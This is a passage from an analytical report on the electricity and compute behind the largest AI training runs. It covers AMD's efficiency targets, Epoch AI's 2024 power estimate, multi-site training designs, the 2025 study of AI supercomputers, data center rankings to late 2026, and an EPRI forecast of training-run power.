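AMD did not expect anyone to build the 500 MW machine and planned to improve efficiency faster than the trend instead. Its deck starts from 21 GW, the power a zettascale machine would draw at 2022 efficiency, and cuts this to 100 MW through better manufacturing processes, chip architecture, packaging and the use of AI. A 100 MW machine would need 10,000 billion FLOP/s per watt, about 190 times Frontier's efficiency. To reach this by 2034, efficiency would have to double roughly every 1.6 years, close to Koomey's original rate.

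Much of the plan concerns moving data. Stacking chips and connecting them more closely can cut the energy of communication up to 50-fold, according to the deck. The deck also shows the power used by servers' memory connections rising despite better efficiency per bit, because processors need more and more data. According to The Next Platform, Su described work with Samsung on doing some calculations inside the memory, which could cut the energy of memory access by up to 85% for certain routines.

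In the AI part of the roadmap, researchers would run part of a physical simulation conventionally, train a model on the results and use the model to estimate the rest. This could reduce the arithmetic a scientific problem needs, but it would not raise a machine's LINPACK score, so the 100 MW figure is not directly comparable with the 500 MW one.

AMD had already set a nearer-term goal of making its computing nodes for AI training and scientific computing 30 times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, or 1.97x a year. It put the industry's trend at about 12-fold over the same period, or 1.64x a year.

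For this goal, AMD defines a node as four accelerators with their host processor and memory. It measures how fast the node multiplies matrices of about 4,000 rows and columns, using 64-bit arithmetic for scientific computing and 16-bit for AI training. It then divides that speed by the node's rated power. This method leaves out the network between nodes, which the better Green500 measurements include. Unlike LINPACK, it also counts gains in the speed of 16-bit arithmetic.

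AMD says it met the goal, announcing a 38-fold improvement in June 2025. In 2024, Su had said that the company was on track and could see a path to more than 100-fold by 2026 or 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lisa Su says AMD is on track to a 100x power efficiency*. On the Green500, the best AMD-based score rose only 10% over part of the same period, from 62.7 billion FLOP/s per watt in June 2022 to 69.1 billion in November 2024.

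AMD's 2023 deck also claims that the MI300 delivers five times the AI performance per watt of the MI250X, but much of that gain comes from the choice of arithmetic. According to the endnotes, AMD compared 8-bit arithmetic on the new chip with 16-bit on the old one, and counted structured sparsity, which skips some multiplications by zero, only for the new chip. Each of those changes normally doubles the peak rate. Removing both leaves a gain of about 1.35x.

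AMD's goal for 2030, announced with the 2025 result, is to make whole racks of AI hardware 20 times as energy-efficient as in 2024. Its measure combines estimates of arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and the bandwidth between chips, for both training and running models. Measuring whole racks reflects the power a site has to supply more closely than measuring nodes does. The goal requires growth of 1.65x a year, almost exactly the industry trend that AMD had earlier promised to beat.

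## Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the power and compute available by 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated how much power US data centers could plausibly get by 2030 and how much training compute that power would support. AMD had worked in the other direction, calculating the power needed to reach a target speed. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would be feasible by 2030, and that power was the constraint most likely to stop developers from going further.

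### What a run on trend would need

The compute of the largest training runs was growing about 4x a year. Continuing that trend from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, gives a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates 1,700 W per GPU, a little above EPRI's 1,500 W because Epoch AI assumes higher overheads. On that basis, Meta's cluster needed 27 MW.

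A run 5,000 times as large would need much less than 5,000 times the power, for three reasons:

- The peak FLOP/s per watt of AI chips, measured at the chip, rose 1.28x a year from 2010 to 2024. Six more years at that rate give roughly a fourfold gain.
- Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic gives another factor of two.
- Training runs had been getting 20% longer each year, which would make them three times as long by 2030.

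Together these gains reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times Meta's 27 MW, or 6 GW. Only the first gain comes from a continuing efficiency trend. The change of format happens once, and Epoch AI doubted that runs would last more than a year, because developers would rather start again with better algorithms.

### The power budget of a campus

A campus can use only the power that its grid connection and its own generators deliver. Epoch AI expected the largest campuses to have 1 to 5 GW by 2030. Amazon already had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania data centers, and press reports described a Microsoft and OpenAI campus that might reach 5 GW. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that sites for 1 GW campuses existed but that it would be hard to find one for 5 GW.

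Building next to a large power plant provides only limited power, because just 27 US plants exceed 2.5 GW and much of their output is already committed under long-term contracts. Northern Virginia, the country's largest data center hub, had about 5 GW for nearly 300 data centers and was on course for about 10 GW by 2030. A single 10 GW campus would use about as much power as the whole region was expected to have by then.

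### The power budget of a network

If several campuses work on the same training run, its power budget is the sum of theirs. To estimate how large that sum could be, Epoch AI started from national capacity. US data centers used a little over 20 GW on average, and they typically draw 40–60% of their rated capacity, which put the total at about 40 GW. The rest of the calculation takes four steps:

- At 15% growth a year, 40 GW becomes about 90 GW by 2030.
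- Ordinary computing, such as web services, grows 8% a year from 37 GW to about 60 GW. That leaves 30 GW for AI, ten times the 3 GW at the end of 2023.
- The largest AI company gets 33% of the AI capacity, which was Google's estimated share of AI chips.
- That company puts 80% of its capacity into one training run, leaving about 8 GW for the run.

The 80% follows if serving existing models takes as much compute as training them did a year earlier. With training compute growing fourfold a year, serving users then takes one-fifth of the total and training the new model takes four-fifths. A company with a very popular product might have to reserve much more for its users.

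The 30 GW figure is the least certain because it is the difference between two larger forecasts. If total capacity grew 10% a year instead of 15%, only about 12 GW would be left for AI and 3 GW for the largest run. At 20% growth, there would be about 60 GW for AI and 16 GW for the largest run. The method also gives AI only the power left over from other uses, although cloud companies could shift some of their other capacity to AI if it paid better. After allowing for such uncertainties, Epoch AI gave a range of 2 to 45 GW for the largest run, which, like its other ranges, is meant as an 80% confidence interval.

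### From gigawatts to FLOP

One gigawatt at 1,700 W per chip would run about 590,000 H100s. Each has a peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, and chips four times as efficient would deliver four times that on the same power. At 40% utilization, one gigawatt in 2030 would therefore achieve about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Over 100 days, that is 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, eight times the total calculated earlier for a gigawatt of H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

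Epoch AI assumed runs of two to nine months. The table applies the same conversion to several power budgets.

| Power budget | Two months | 100 days | Nine months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 GW (small campus) | 1.0 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 4.4 × 10^28 |
| 5 GW (large campus) | 4.9 × 10^28 | 8.1 × 10^28 | 2.2 × 10^29 |
| 2 GW (small network) | 2.0 × 10^28 | 3.3 × 10^28 | 8.8 × 10^28 |
| 8 GW (central network estimate) | 7.8 × 10^28 | 1.3 × 10^29 | 3.5 × 10^29 |
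| 45 GW (large network) | 4.4 × 10^29 | 7.3 × 10^29 | 2.0 × 10^30 |

Epoch AI's published ranges are 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP for a campus and 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP for a network. The table matches three of these four limits and falls slightly below the fourth. The match is not exact because Epoch AI drew the inputs from probability distributions instead of multiplying extremes. Epoch AI also assumed that some inputs are correlated, with runs tending to be longer when chips improve slowly.

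Training duration matters almost as much as power. An 8 GW network would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in about five months. A 5 GW campus would need eight months by this calculation, and over 300 days by Epoch AI's estimate. If developers stayed with 16-bit precision, every figure in the table would halve.

### Power against chips, data and latency

Epoch AI estimated three other limits on the largest run possible by 2030.

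| Constraint | Largest training run, FLOP |
| --- | --- |
| Power, for a network of sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Power was the tightest constraint, followed by chip production. The median chip forecast allowed a training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, using the equivalent of 100 million H100s. But Epoch AI thought power might be easier to expand than chip production. The US had added a net 250 GW of gas generation between 2000 and 2010, whereas AI chips depend on a few companies for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. The grid was a bigger obstacle to expanding power than generation was, because new transmission lines typically took about ten years and new power plants waited an average of five years for a connection.

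Data was the most uncertain limit. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. With the usual balance between model size and data, that is enough for a training run of only about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. However much power a developer had, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would also require images, video or AI-generated text to be useful for training.

Latency limits training because a model learns from batches of data one after another, and each batch takes some minimum time. The estimated latency limit was well above what the power supply would allow.

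### How several sites can share a run

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each batch of data, the computers calculate a gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter. In data parallelism, each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The sites then combine their gradients, and every copy makes the same update. The sites need to communicate only once per batch, whereas splitting the calculations within a layer between sites would require them to communicate far more often.

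Epoch AI first applied this idea to an 11,000 km fiber ring joining the main US data center hubs. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to go around the ring, and synchronization needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds. That leaves time for 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens per batch, the delay would allow a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, far more than the power supply would allow.

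Bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, was a tighter constraint. Epoch AI expected 4 to 20 petabits (10^15 bits) per second between neighboring sites by 2030, enough for training runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP. At 4 petabits per second, bandwidth would limit a 45 GW network before power did.

### The 10-gigawatt design

Epoch AI's later article *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a network of 23 sites in the eastern US, joined by 4,800 km of fiber. Each site is beside a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, for a total of almost exactly 10 GW. The largest plant, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could in a year because it runs mainly at times of peak demand.

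The design uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, which are already on sale and hold 72 GPUs each. With cooling and other overheads, each rack needs 196 kW, so 10 GW supports about 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. Their combined peak is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. At 30% utilization, they would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days.

This is about a third of what the 2024 assumptions give for the same power and duration. The gap is due partly to the lower utilization and partly to chips that are less efficient than assumed. The racks deliver about 1.8 × 10^12 peak 8-bit FLOP per joule of facility power, which is 1.6 times the H100 figure in the 2024 estimate. That estimate assumed a fourfold gain by 2030.

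Epoch AI considers using the network to train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for any given token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. The time available for each synchronization depends on the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer updates, but increasing the batch beyond a critical size brings little further benefit. Epoch AI extrapolates a critical size of 1.1 billion tokens from published experiments, so a 100-day run would need about 1.8 million updates, one every 4.8 seconds. The target is to synchronize within 250 milliseconds, which would lengthen the run by at most five days.

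Two delays make up the synchronization time:

- Light takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber, or 24 milliseconds for the whole network. The switches at each site add less than a millisecond in total.
- At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient contains about 1.15 petabits. A link carrying 6 petabits per second sends it in about 190 milliseconds.

The total is about 220 milliseconds, just within the target. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable that carries 200 terabits (trillion bits) per second.

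The delay depends heavily on the batch size. DeepSeek v3, a large language model from China, used batches of up to 63 million tokens. At that size, each batch would take 0.27 seconds, and the same synchronization would add about 80 days to the run. The operator could reduce this delay by buying more bandwidth or by sending some gradients while the chips are still calculating others. The five-day figure assumes that sending and calculating don't overlap.

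Even so, the network costs little compared with the data centers it connects. Digging the trenches costs about $53,000 per kilometer and the fiber about $6,700, for a total of $290 million. Switches add $120 million, bringing the network's cost to $410 million. That is less than 0.5% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers, and under 0.2% of the total once the $150 billion for racks is included.

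### Objections to the design

Training across many sites requires more complicated software for scheduling, synchronization and saving the model's state in case of failure. A single campus is also safer if methods change, because it can run anything designed for a distributed network, while a new method that required constant communication might not work between distant sites. Epoch AI accepts both points but notes that developers use a growing share of training compute to generate synthetic data and for reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts at tasks. Sites can do much of that work independently.

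Reliability is a more immediate concern because, in ordinary synchronized training, one failed machine can hold up all the others. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes hardware interruptions several times an hour. Even so, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run achieved 93% goodput, the share of time that produces useful training progress. Gemini 1.0 had achieved 97% by a similar measure. Google had also trained the largest Gemini 1.0 model across several data centers, so the lower figure is probably due more to the size of the later run than to the use of several sites.

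Looser synchronization could reduce the damage from failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) divides a cluster into groups that each train their own copy of the model. It splits the parameters into 24 fragments, and at every step each group sends one fragment to a central program. While the groups keep training, the program merges the versions it has received without waiting for groups that have failed or fallen behind.

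The team simulated failures among 1.2 million chips, each breaking down once a year on average, or one failure about every 26 seconds. With eight groups, goodput was 88%, compared with 58% for conventional training that could continue on fewer chips after a failure. A model with 5 billion parameters scored about the same on text and image tests with either method. The researchers simulated the failures on a cluster of only thousands of chips, and the largest model they compared had 9 billion parameters. The results are good evidence that the method tolerates failures, but weaker evidence that it would preserve the quality of a model thousands of times larger.

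Permits are a problem for both kinds of project. Laying fiber across state lines requires many approvals, although developers could use some of the idle cable already in the ground. Epoch AI argues that smaller sites connect to the grid sooner, since requests above 200 MW take more than 55 months. But every site in its design exceeds 200 MW, so splitting 10 GW into 23 parts would not avoid that delay unless the nearby power plants made connection easier. Smaller sites are less of a financial risk to utilities, because if an AI company failed, a utility could find new customers for a few hundred megawatts more easily than for several gigawatts.

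A network lets a developer use spare supply in more places, but it doesn't add to that supply. The spare capacity of the 23 gas plants is an annual average, and the plants run when demand peaks, which is when the grid has the least to spare. Epoch AI does not expect those plants to be available, but it cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the US grid could supply 76 GW to new data centers if the data centers cut their use for the equivalent of 22 hours a year. That would be more than enough for one 10 GW run, though other developers and customers would compete for it.

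For these reasons, Epoch AI expected companies to first build the largest campuses they could and to prefer networks only above about 10 GW. Developers' plans at the time fit that view. Crusoe, a data center company, was building a 1.8 GW site in Wyoming that it said could grow to 10 GW.

### Multi-site training in 2025 and 2026

Google trained models across data centers before power was the obvious reason to do so. According to the technical report *Gemini* (2023), Google trained Gemini Ultra on linked groups of up to 4,096 chips in several data centers, splitting the model within each group and the data between groups. It again split the data between groups for Gemini 2.5, with 8,960 newer chips in each group. Epoch AI guesses that these groups were in two to four nearby buildings and drew 20 to 200 MW in total. If so, the run shows that Google could coordinate training across several buildings,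 but not that it could combine the power supplies of distant regions.

The 2025 governance paper *Distributed and Decentralised Training* reports that OpenAI used several data centers to train GPT-4.5, but the distances between them are not public. In May 2025, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

In November 2025, Microsoft made the most direct connection between power and multi-site training. It linked a new data center in Atlanta with one in Wisconsin, about 700 miles (1,100 km) away according to GeekWire, on a dedicated fiber network. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the availability of land and power made it necessary to spread work across locations. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said nobody had yet faced the problem of training across regions because nobody else had reached Microsoft's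 scale.

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes separate networks for chips within a rack, racks within a site, and traffic between sites, so that each job can use the connections it needs. The sites can also do different kinds of work, such as pre-training at one and synthetic data generation at another. Microsoft did not name a model trained across both sites, so its announcements are better evidence of what it built than of how well a single large run performs there.

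Smaller operators have begun to do the same. The networking company DriveNets (2026) announced in July that it had connected two GPU clusters 52 miles (84 km) apart for the data center operator WhiteFiber. It called this the first commercial deployment of its kind, though that depends on whether Google's and Microsoft's networks count. The link carries 111 terabits per second, about a fiftieth of the capacity between neighboring sites in the 10 GW design.

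By November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, Cisco and Marvell were developing routers and optical equipment to link sites. Google had introduced Virgo, a network designed to treat a whole campus as one system for AI jobs too large for a single data center. However, a campus may have only one grid connection, so combining its buildings does not necessarily increase the power available to a training run.

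Google DeepMind (2026) also used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions over much slower links, of 2 to 5 gigabits (billion bits) per second. Sending the model's full gradient in 16-bit format over such a link would take 38 to 96 seconds, so conventional synchronization after every batch would have been impractical. The method worked without new fiber, but the model in the 10 GW design is 6,000 times as large.

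## The 2025 study of 500 AI supercomputers

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate used the efficiency trend of individual chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimated the trend for whole installations, including servers, networks and cooling. Three of its four authors worked at Epoch AI. The team collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and found that the leading systems' performance grew 2.5x a year while their power needs doubled every year. If both trends continued, the leading system of 2030 would need 9 GW.

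### Collecting the data

Companies rarely submit their AI clusters to the TOP500 because running the LINPACK benchmark would take the machines away from profitable work. The researchers therefore searched the web, using queries such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" for each 12-day window from January 2019 to March 2025. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites. This produced about 2,500 candidates, which they checked by hand. They also added TOP500 machines with AI chips and clusters that developers had mentioned when describing large training runs.

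To qualify, a system had to use chips suitable for AI training, occupy a single campus and, when it opened, have at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer. Performance here means theoretical peak performance.

The full database had 825 entries. The researchers removed systems outside the definition, possible duplicates, doubtful reports, clusters that might span several sites, and projects that were still only planned. That left 470 systems, of which 389 had opened since the start of 2019. The growth rates come from just 57 of them, which ranked in the world's top ten by 16-bit speed when they opened.

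The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and the coverage is uneven. It includes 20–37% of all H100s made by the end of 2024, less than 4% of Google's own AI chips, 43% of Meta's chips and none of Apple's. A growth rate can still be accurate if the missing share stays constant. The dataset probably also omits a record holder, which is a more serious problem. The study lists a Meta cluster of about 25,000 H100s as the leader in June 2024 and xAI's Colossus as the leader in March 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, already had the computing power of 80,000 H100s in August 2024. Because the trend is fitted to only 57 data points, a few such omissions could noticeably change its slope.

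### Estimating power

Owners had reported the power needs of only 15% of the systems. For most of the others the researchers used a formula:

power = chip's thermal design power × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE

The factor of 2.03 covers processors, network switches and storage, and comes from the specifications of Nvidia's eight-H100 server. The researchers assumed that the PUE of AI data centers stayed 0.29 below the US average, falling from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025. Colossus had 200,000 chips, a mix of H100s and H200s, which are similar but have more memory. Each chip is rated at 700 W, so the formula gives 1,563 W per chip and 313 MW in total, which the paper rounds to 300 MW. The figure per chip is between EPRI's 1,500 W and Epoch AI's earlier 1,700 W.

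TOP500 machines needed a different correction, because the list gives average power during the benchmark. Pilz and colleagues multiplied that average by 1.5 to estimate peak power, and then by PUE. This raises Frontier's figure from 21.1 MW to 37 MW, although Tom's Hardware reported a peak of 29 MW. If the correction is generally too high, it understates the efficiency of the government machines that dominated the early years and overstates how fast efficiency has improved since then.

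The researchers compared reported and estimated power for the systems that had both figures and found a correlation of 0.97. This shows that the formula ranks systems well, but the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were 30% too low.

The fixed factor of 2.03 also limits what the efficiency trend can measure. When the formula supplies the power figure, efficiency can change only if the chip or the PUE changes. The assumed fall in PUE adds about 1.7% a year to efficiency, or 6% of the efficiency growth on a logarithmic scale. The trend therefore mostly reflects the chips' advertised speed per watt and does not capture changes in utilization.

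### The growth factors

The table gives growth per year from 2019 to March 2025, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets. Performance and efficiency are for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Quantity | All leading systems | Company-owned systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | 2.54x (2.35–2.74) | 2.69x (2.47–2.92) |
| Number of chips | 1.60x (1.45–1.78) | 1.82x (1.66–2.00) |
| Performance per chip | 1.60x (1.49–1.71) | 1.50x (1.44–1.57) |
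| Power | 1.95x (1.77–2.15) | 2.16x (1.98–2.35) |
| Energy efficiency | 1.34x (1.25–1.43) | 1.27x (1.23–1.31) |
| Hardware cost | 1.92x (1.76–2.11) | 2.06x (1.88–2.26) |

About three quarters of the growth in performance came from using more electricity. Performance is power multiplied by efficiency, so their contributions add on a logarithmic scale. Power's share is log 1.95 ÷ log 2.54, or 72%, and efficiency's is 31%. The shares total slightly more than 100% because the researchers fitted each trend separately. With their rounded figures of 2.0x and 2.5x, power's share is 76%. Over six years the performance trend rises about 270-fold, but at constant power the efficiency trend would have allowed only a sixfold increase.

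Power's share is 78% for company-owned systems, which carry out nearly all large training runs. Their energy efficiency grew only 1.27x a year, doubling every 2.9 years. This is probably the better rate for forecasting training clusters, although it also depends on the fixed overhead factor.

The growth factors describe the leading systems as a group, and the performance of the single fastest system grew more slowly. In January 2019 the fastest was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge with 13 MW and a peak of 3.46 × 10^18 FLOP/s. In March 2025 it was Colossus, which was 57 times as fast as Summit and needed 23 times the power. Between the two, performance grew 1.9x a year, power 1.7x and efficiency only 1.16x, so power accounts for 78% of the performance growth. Summit was far ahead of most other systems of its time, so starting the comparison there understates the general trend.

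Efficiency grew faster, at 1.51x a year (1.39–1.63), when the researchers calculated it using each chip's fastest number format (32, 16 or 8 bits). That rate includes the gain from moving to shorter formats. For 8-bit arithmetic alone, efficiency grew 1.26x a year from July 2021.

Hardware cost rose almost exactly as fast as power, so the hardware cost per megawatt stayed roughly constant. The cost data are weaker. Pilz and colleagues mostly started from public chip prices, added server and network costs, and assumed a 15% discount. They expect 90% of their estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost.

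These growth rates are consistent with the growth of training compute. The performance of company-owned systems, measured in each chip's fastest number format, grew 3.0x a year, and the longest training runs became about 1.4x longer each year. Multiplied together, these give 4.2x a year, which matches the measured growth in compute for the largest training runs from 2018 to 2024. The largest company systems consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs needed, so a forecast of the largest system's performance does not directly predict the compute of the largest run.

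### The comparison with supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues describe their 1.34x as roughly in line with the 1.31x a year that Benhari and colleagues (2024) found for the most efficient TOP500 machines, although the two rates measure quite different things.

| | AI supercomputers, 1.34x | TOP500 machines, 1.31x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number format | 16-bit | 64-bit |
| Speed | Theoretical peak | LINPACK result |
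| Machines | The fastest | The most efficient |
| Power | Whole data center at peak | Machine during the benchmark |
| Period | 2019–2025 | 2013–2023 |
| Calculation | Regression on leading systems | First and last values |

The 1.31x annual growth rate is calculated from two values, 4.5 billion FLOP/s per watt in 2013 and 65 billion in 2023, so it depends heavily on the starting value. Starting from Eurora's 3.2 billion in 2013 gives 1.35x, which is slightly above the AI rate instead of slightly below it.

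The difference between the fastest and the most efficient machines may matter less, because median efficiency closely follows the maximum in Benhari et al.'s data. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the fastest supercomputers to show a similar trend.

The difference in dates is harder to dismiss, because the two periods overlap only from 2019 to 2023. The Green500's progress slowed sharply after June 2022, near the end of Benhari et al.'s data, while AI developers kept getting more efficient chips. The two averages can therefore be similar even if the trends have already diverged.

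Two groups of machines with different owners, workloads and number formats both became about a third more efficient each year over long periods, so 1.3x to 1.4x per year is a reasonable range for the historical rate. This agreement does not show that Green500 data can be used to predict the efficiency of AI hardware year by year, or that either trend will continue.

The AI data are also too imprecise to rule out any of the rates that earlier forecasters used. The interval of 1.25x to 1.43x per year includes Koomey's doubling times of 2.1 and 2.6 years and AMD's of 2.2 years. Over a decade, the lower end of the interval gives a ninefold gain and the upper end a 36-fold gain.

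The performance of the fastest TOP500 machine grew 1.45x a year from 1994 to 2023, compared with 2.54x for leading AI systems. Pilz and colleagues attribute the gap to better AI chips and faster growth in spending. If efficiency rose at about the same rate in both groups, spending must explain most of the gap, because AI companies paid for much larger machines. Dividing 1.45 by the annual efficiency growth of 1.31x suggests that the top supercomputers' power grew only about 1.1x a year, although the two rates cover different periods.

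### The extrapolation to 2030

To forecast the leading AI supercomputer, Pilz and colleagues started from Colossus and applied the growth factors for all leading systems.

| Date | 16-bit FLOP/s | AI chips | Power | Hardware cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 (Colossus) | 2 × 10^20 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| June 2026 | 5 × 10^20 | 300,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| June 2027 | 1 × 10^21 | 500,000 | 1 GW | $25 billion |
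| June 2028 | 3 × 10^21 | 800,000 | 2 GW | $50 billion |
| June 2029 | 8 × 10^21 | 1.3 million | 5 GW | $100 billion |
| June 2030 | 2 × 10^22 | 2 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

At 1.95x growth per year, 313 MW becomes 8.8 GW after five years, which rounds to 9 GW. But June 2030 is five and a quarter years after March 2025, so the table seems to leave out three months of growth. Counting from March 2025, the same trend gives about 720 MW in June 2026, 1.4 GW in June 2027 and 10.4 GW in June 2030.

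The uncertainty in the growth rate matters more. Over five years, the confidence interval for power growth gives a range of 5 to 14 GW. The growth rate for company-owned systems gives nearly 15 GW, and a company would probably build any such machine.

Pilz and colleagues thought developers could obtain the chips and money. Two million chips would be 1–27% of the annual production they projected for 2030, and Amazon alone planned to spend more than $100 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. They were less confident about the electricity, because no existing industrial site used several gigawatts. They thought a 2 GW system was likely feasible in 2028, but expected power to become the main constraint after that and push developers to train across several sites.

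### What companies had built by November 2026

Less than two years after Colossus reached 200,000 chips, the largest sites used over three times as much power as it did then. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves the AI company Anthropic, first in November with about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2, which led the ranking in September, has about 946 MW, and Stargate Abilene has about 824 MW.

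These figures cover only the computing equipment, whereas the study's forecast was for the whole facility. Epoch AI converts them to facility power by multiplying by a peak PUE, normally about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. This gives about 1.24 GW for New Carlisle and about 1.32 GW for Colossus 2, so Colossus 2 may need the larger power supply even though its computing equipment uses less power. Both sites had passed the 1 GW forecast for June 2027 at least seven months early.

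Part of that lead comes from different PUE assumptions. The study used an annual average of 1.10, while Epoch AI's ranking allows for the hours when cooling needs the most power. Comparing only the computing equipment avoids this problem. Without PUE, the study's formula gives 284 MW for Colossus, close to the 280 MW that Epoch AI gives elsewhere. Growth of 1.95x a year from there gives about 870 MW in November 2026, which puts New Carlisle 19% above the trend. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the forecast was about right, and perhaps slightly low.

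From Colossus to New Carlisle, power grew 2.16x a year, the same as the study's rate for company-owned systems. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3x a year. This is above the study's confidence interval for all leading systems but within the one for company-owned systems. The forecast would have been closer if it had used the rate for company-owned systems.

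Computing capacity grew even faster. Epoch AI found that record capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing 3.3x a year. In late May 2026, Meta's Prometheus site held the record with the equivalent of 760,000 H100s, compared with the study's forecast of 500,000 for June.

Dividing the two growth rates gives an efficiency gain of about 1.43x a year, close to the roughly 40% a year in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Power again accounts for about 70% of the growth. But this calculation mixes different sites, because the site with the most power may not have the most computing capacity. In November 2026, New Carlisle had the most power, but Epoch AI described Colossus 2 as having the most computing capacity.

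Colossus 2 and Abilene allow a more direct check. Together they have the computing power of about 2.1 million H100s, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by ITPro. With 1,770 MW of computing equipment, that is 843 W per H100-equivalent, compared with 1,421 W for the original Colossus by the study's formula. Efficiency rose 1.69-fold in 20 months, or about 1.37x a year, slightly faster than the study's 1.34x. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because most of the gain probably comes from Nvidia's move from the H100's generation to Blackwell, and when Epoch AI knows a site's chips, it calculates power from their servers' ratings instead of measuring it.

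A data center's capacity is also an upper limit on what one training run can use there. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data center, even if no network connects them, whereas the study required a single campus. Operators may also divide a site among several users and jobs. The ranking of sites changes again under a still broader definition. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, describes a ranking led by two groups of Google campuses, around Omaha and Columbus.

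The largest planned site in Epoch AI's ranking is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which should have 2,263 MW of computing equipment by the second quarter of 2028. At a PUE of 1.2, it would need 2.7 GW. That is more than the 2 GW in the study's table, but it matches the study's trend when calculated with exact dates. Continuing the recent ten-month doubling would require about 3.9 GW of computing equipment by June 2028. Epoch AI counts only projects already under construction, and some sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a larger site could still appear by then.

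Plans for 2030 are less certain. The largest planned site that Epoch AI rated as likely in the study's dataset was a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. That is a little over half of the projected 9 GW, and it was unclear whether the campus would operate as a single cluster.

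## The Epoch AI and EPRI forecast of power for the largest training runs

In August 2025, EPRI published a forecast by Epoch AI of the power that the largest training runs will need, not the capacity of the sites that host them. The forecast need rises from roughly 100 MW in early 2025 to 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. Unlike Epoch AI's 2024 study, this is a forecast of demand and does not determine whether that much electricity could be supplied. At 16 GW, a single run would use more than 1% of US generating capacity.

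The forecast calculates growth in power by dividing growth in training compute by growth in training duration and in energy efficiency, using the identity introduced earlier. EPRI assumed that each year training compute would grow 4.2x (3.6–4.9x), energy efficiency 1.33x to 1.52x, and training duration 1.10x to 1.20x.

### Training compute

The 4.2x figure comes from a 2024 Epoch AI analysis of models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. A single trend from 2010 to May 2024 gives growth of 5.3x a year, but a trend with one slowdown, around 2018, fits the data better. After the slowdown, training compute grew 4.2x a year.

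That rate depends on leaving out two models, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. These Go-playing systems used exceptional amounts of compute for their time, most of it to simulate games. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterward, at 3.3x a year. Excluding them is reasonable because they have little in common with today's language models, but the choice changes the 2030 power forecast more than threefold. Compute for the largest language models alone had grown about 5x a year since mid-2020.

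Epoch AI also checked whether such rates would have predicted later models. GPT-3 used 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. Growth of 4x a year from there gives 1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates used 2 × 10^25, and 4 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra, which it estimates used 5 × 10^25. These projections are close, but the 4x rate came from data that included both models. Data from before GPT-3 alone would have given rates from 3x to 7x a year, depending on which models were included.

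EPRI expected growth of about 4x a year to continue in the near term, partly because companies had already committed the money. Reasoning models do more computation while answering, which could draw spending away from training, but EPRI argued that these models also need training and improve with more of it. It was still confident that growth would slow eventually, almost certainly by the 2030s, since hardware costs that double every year rise a thousandfold in a decade.

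### Chip efficiency

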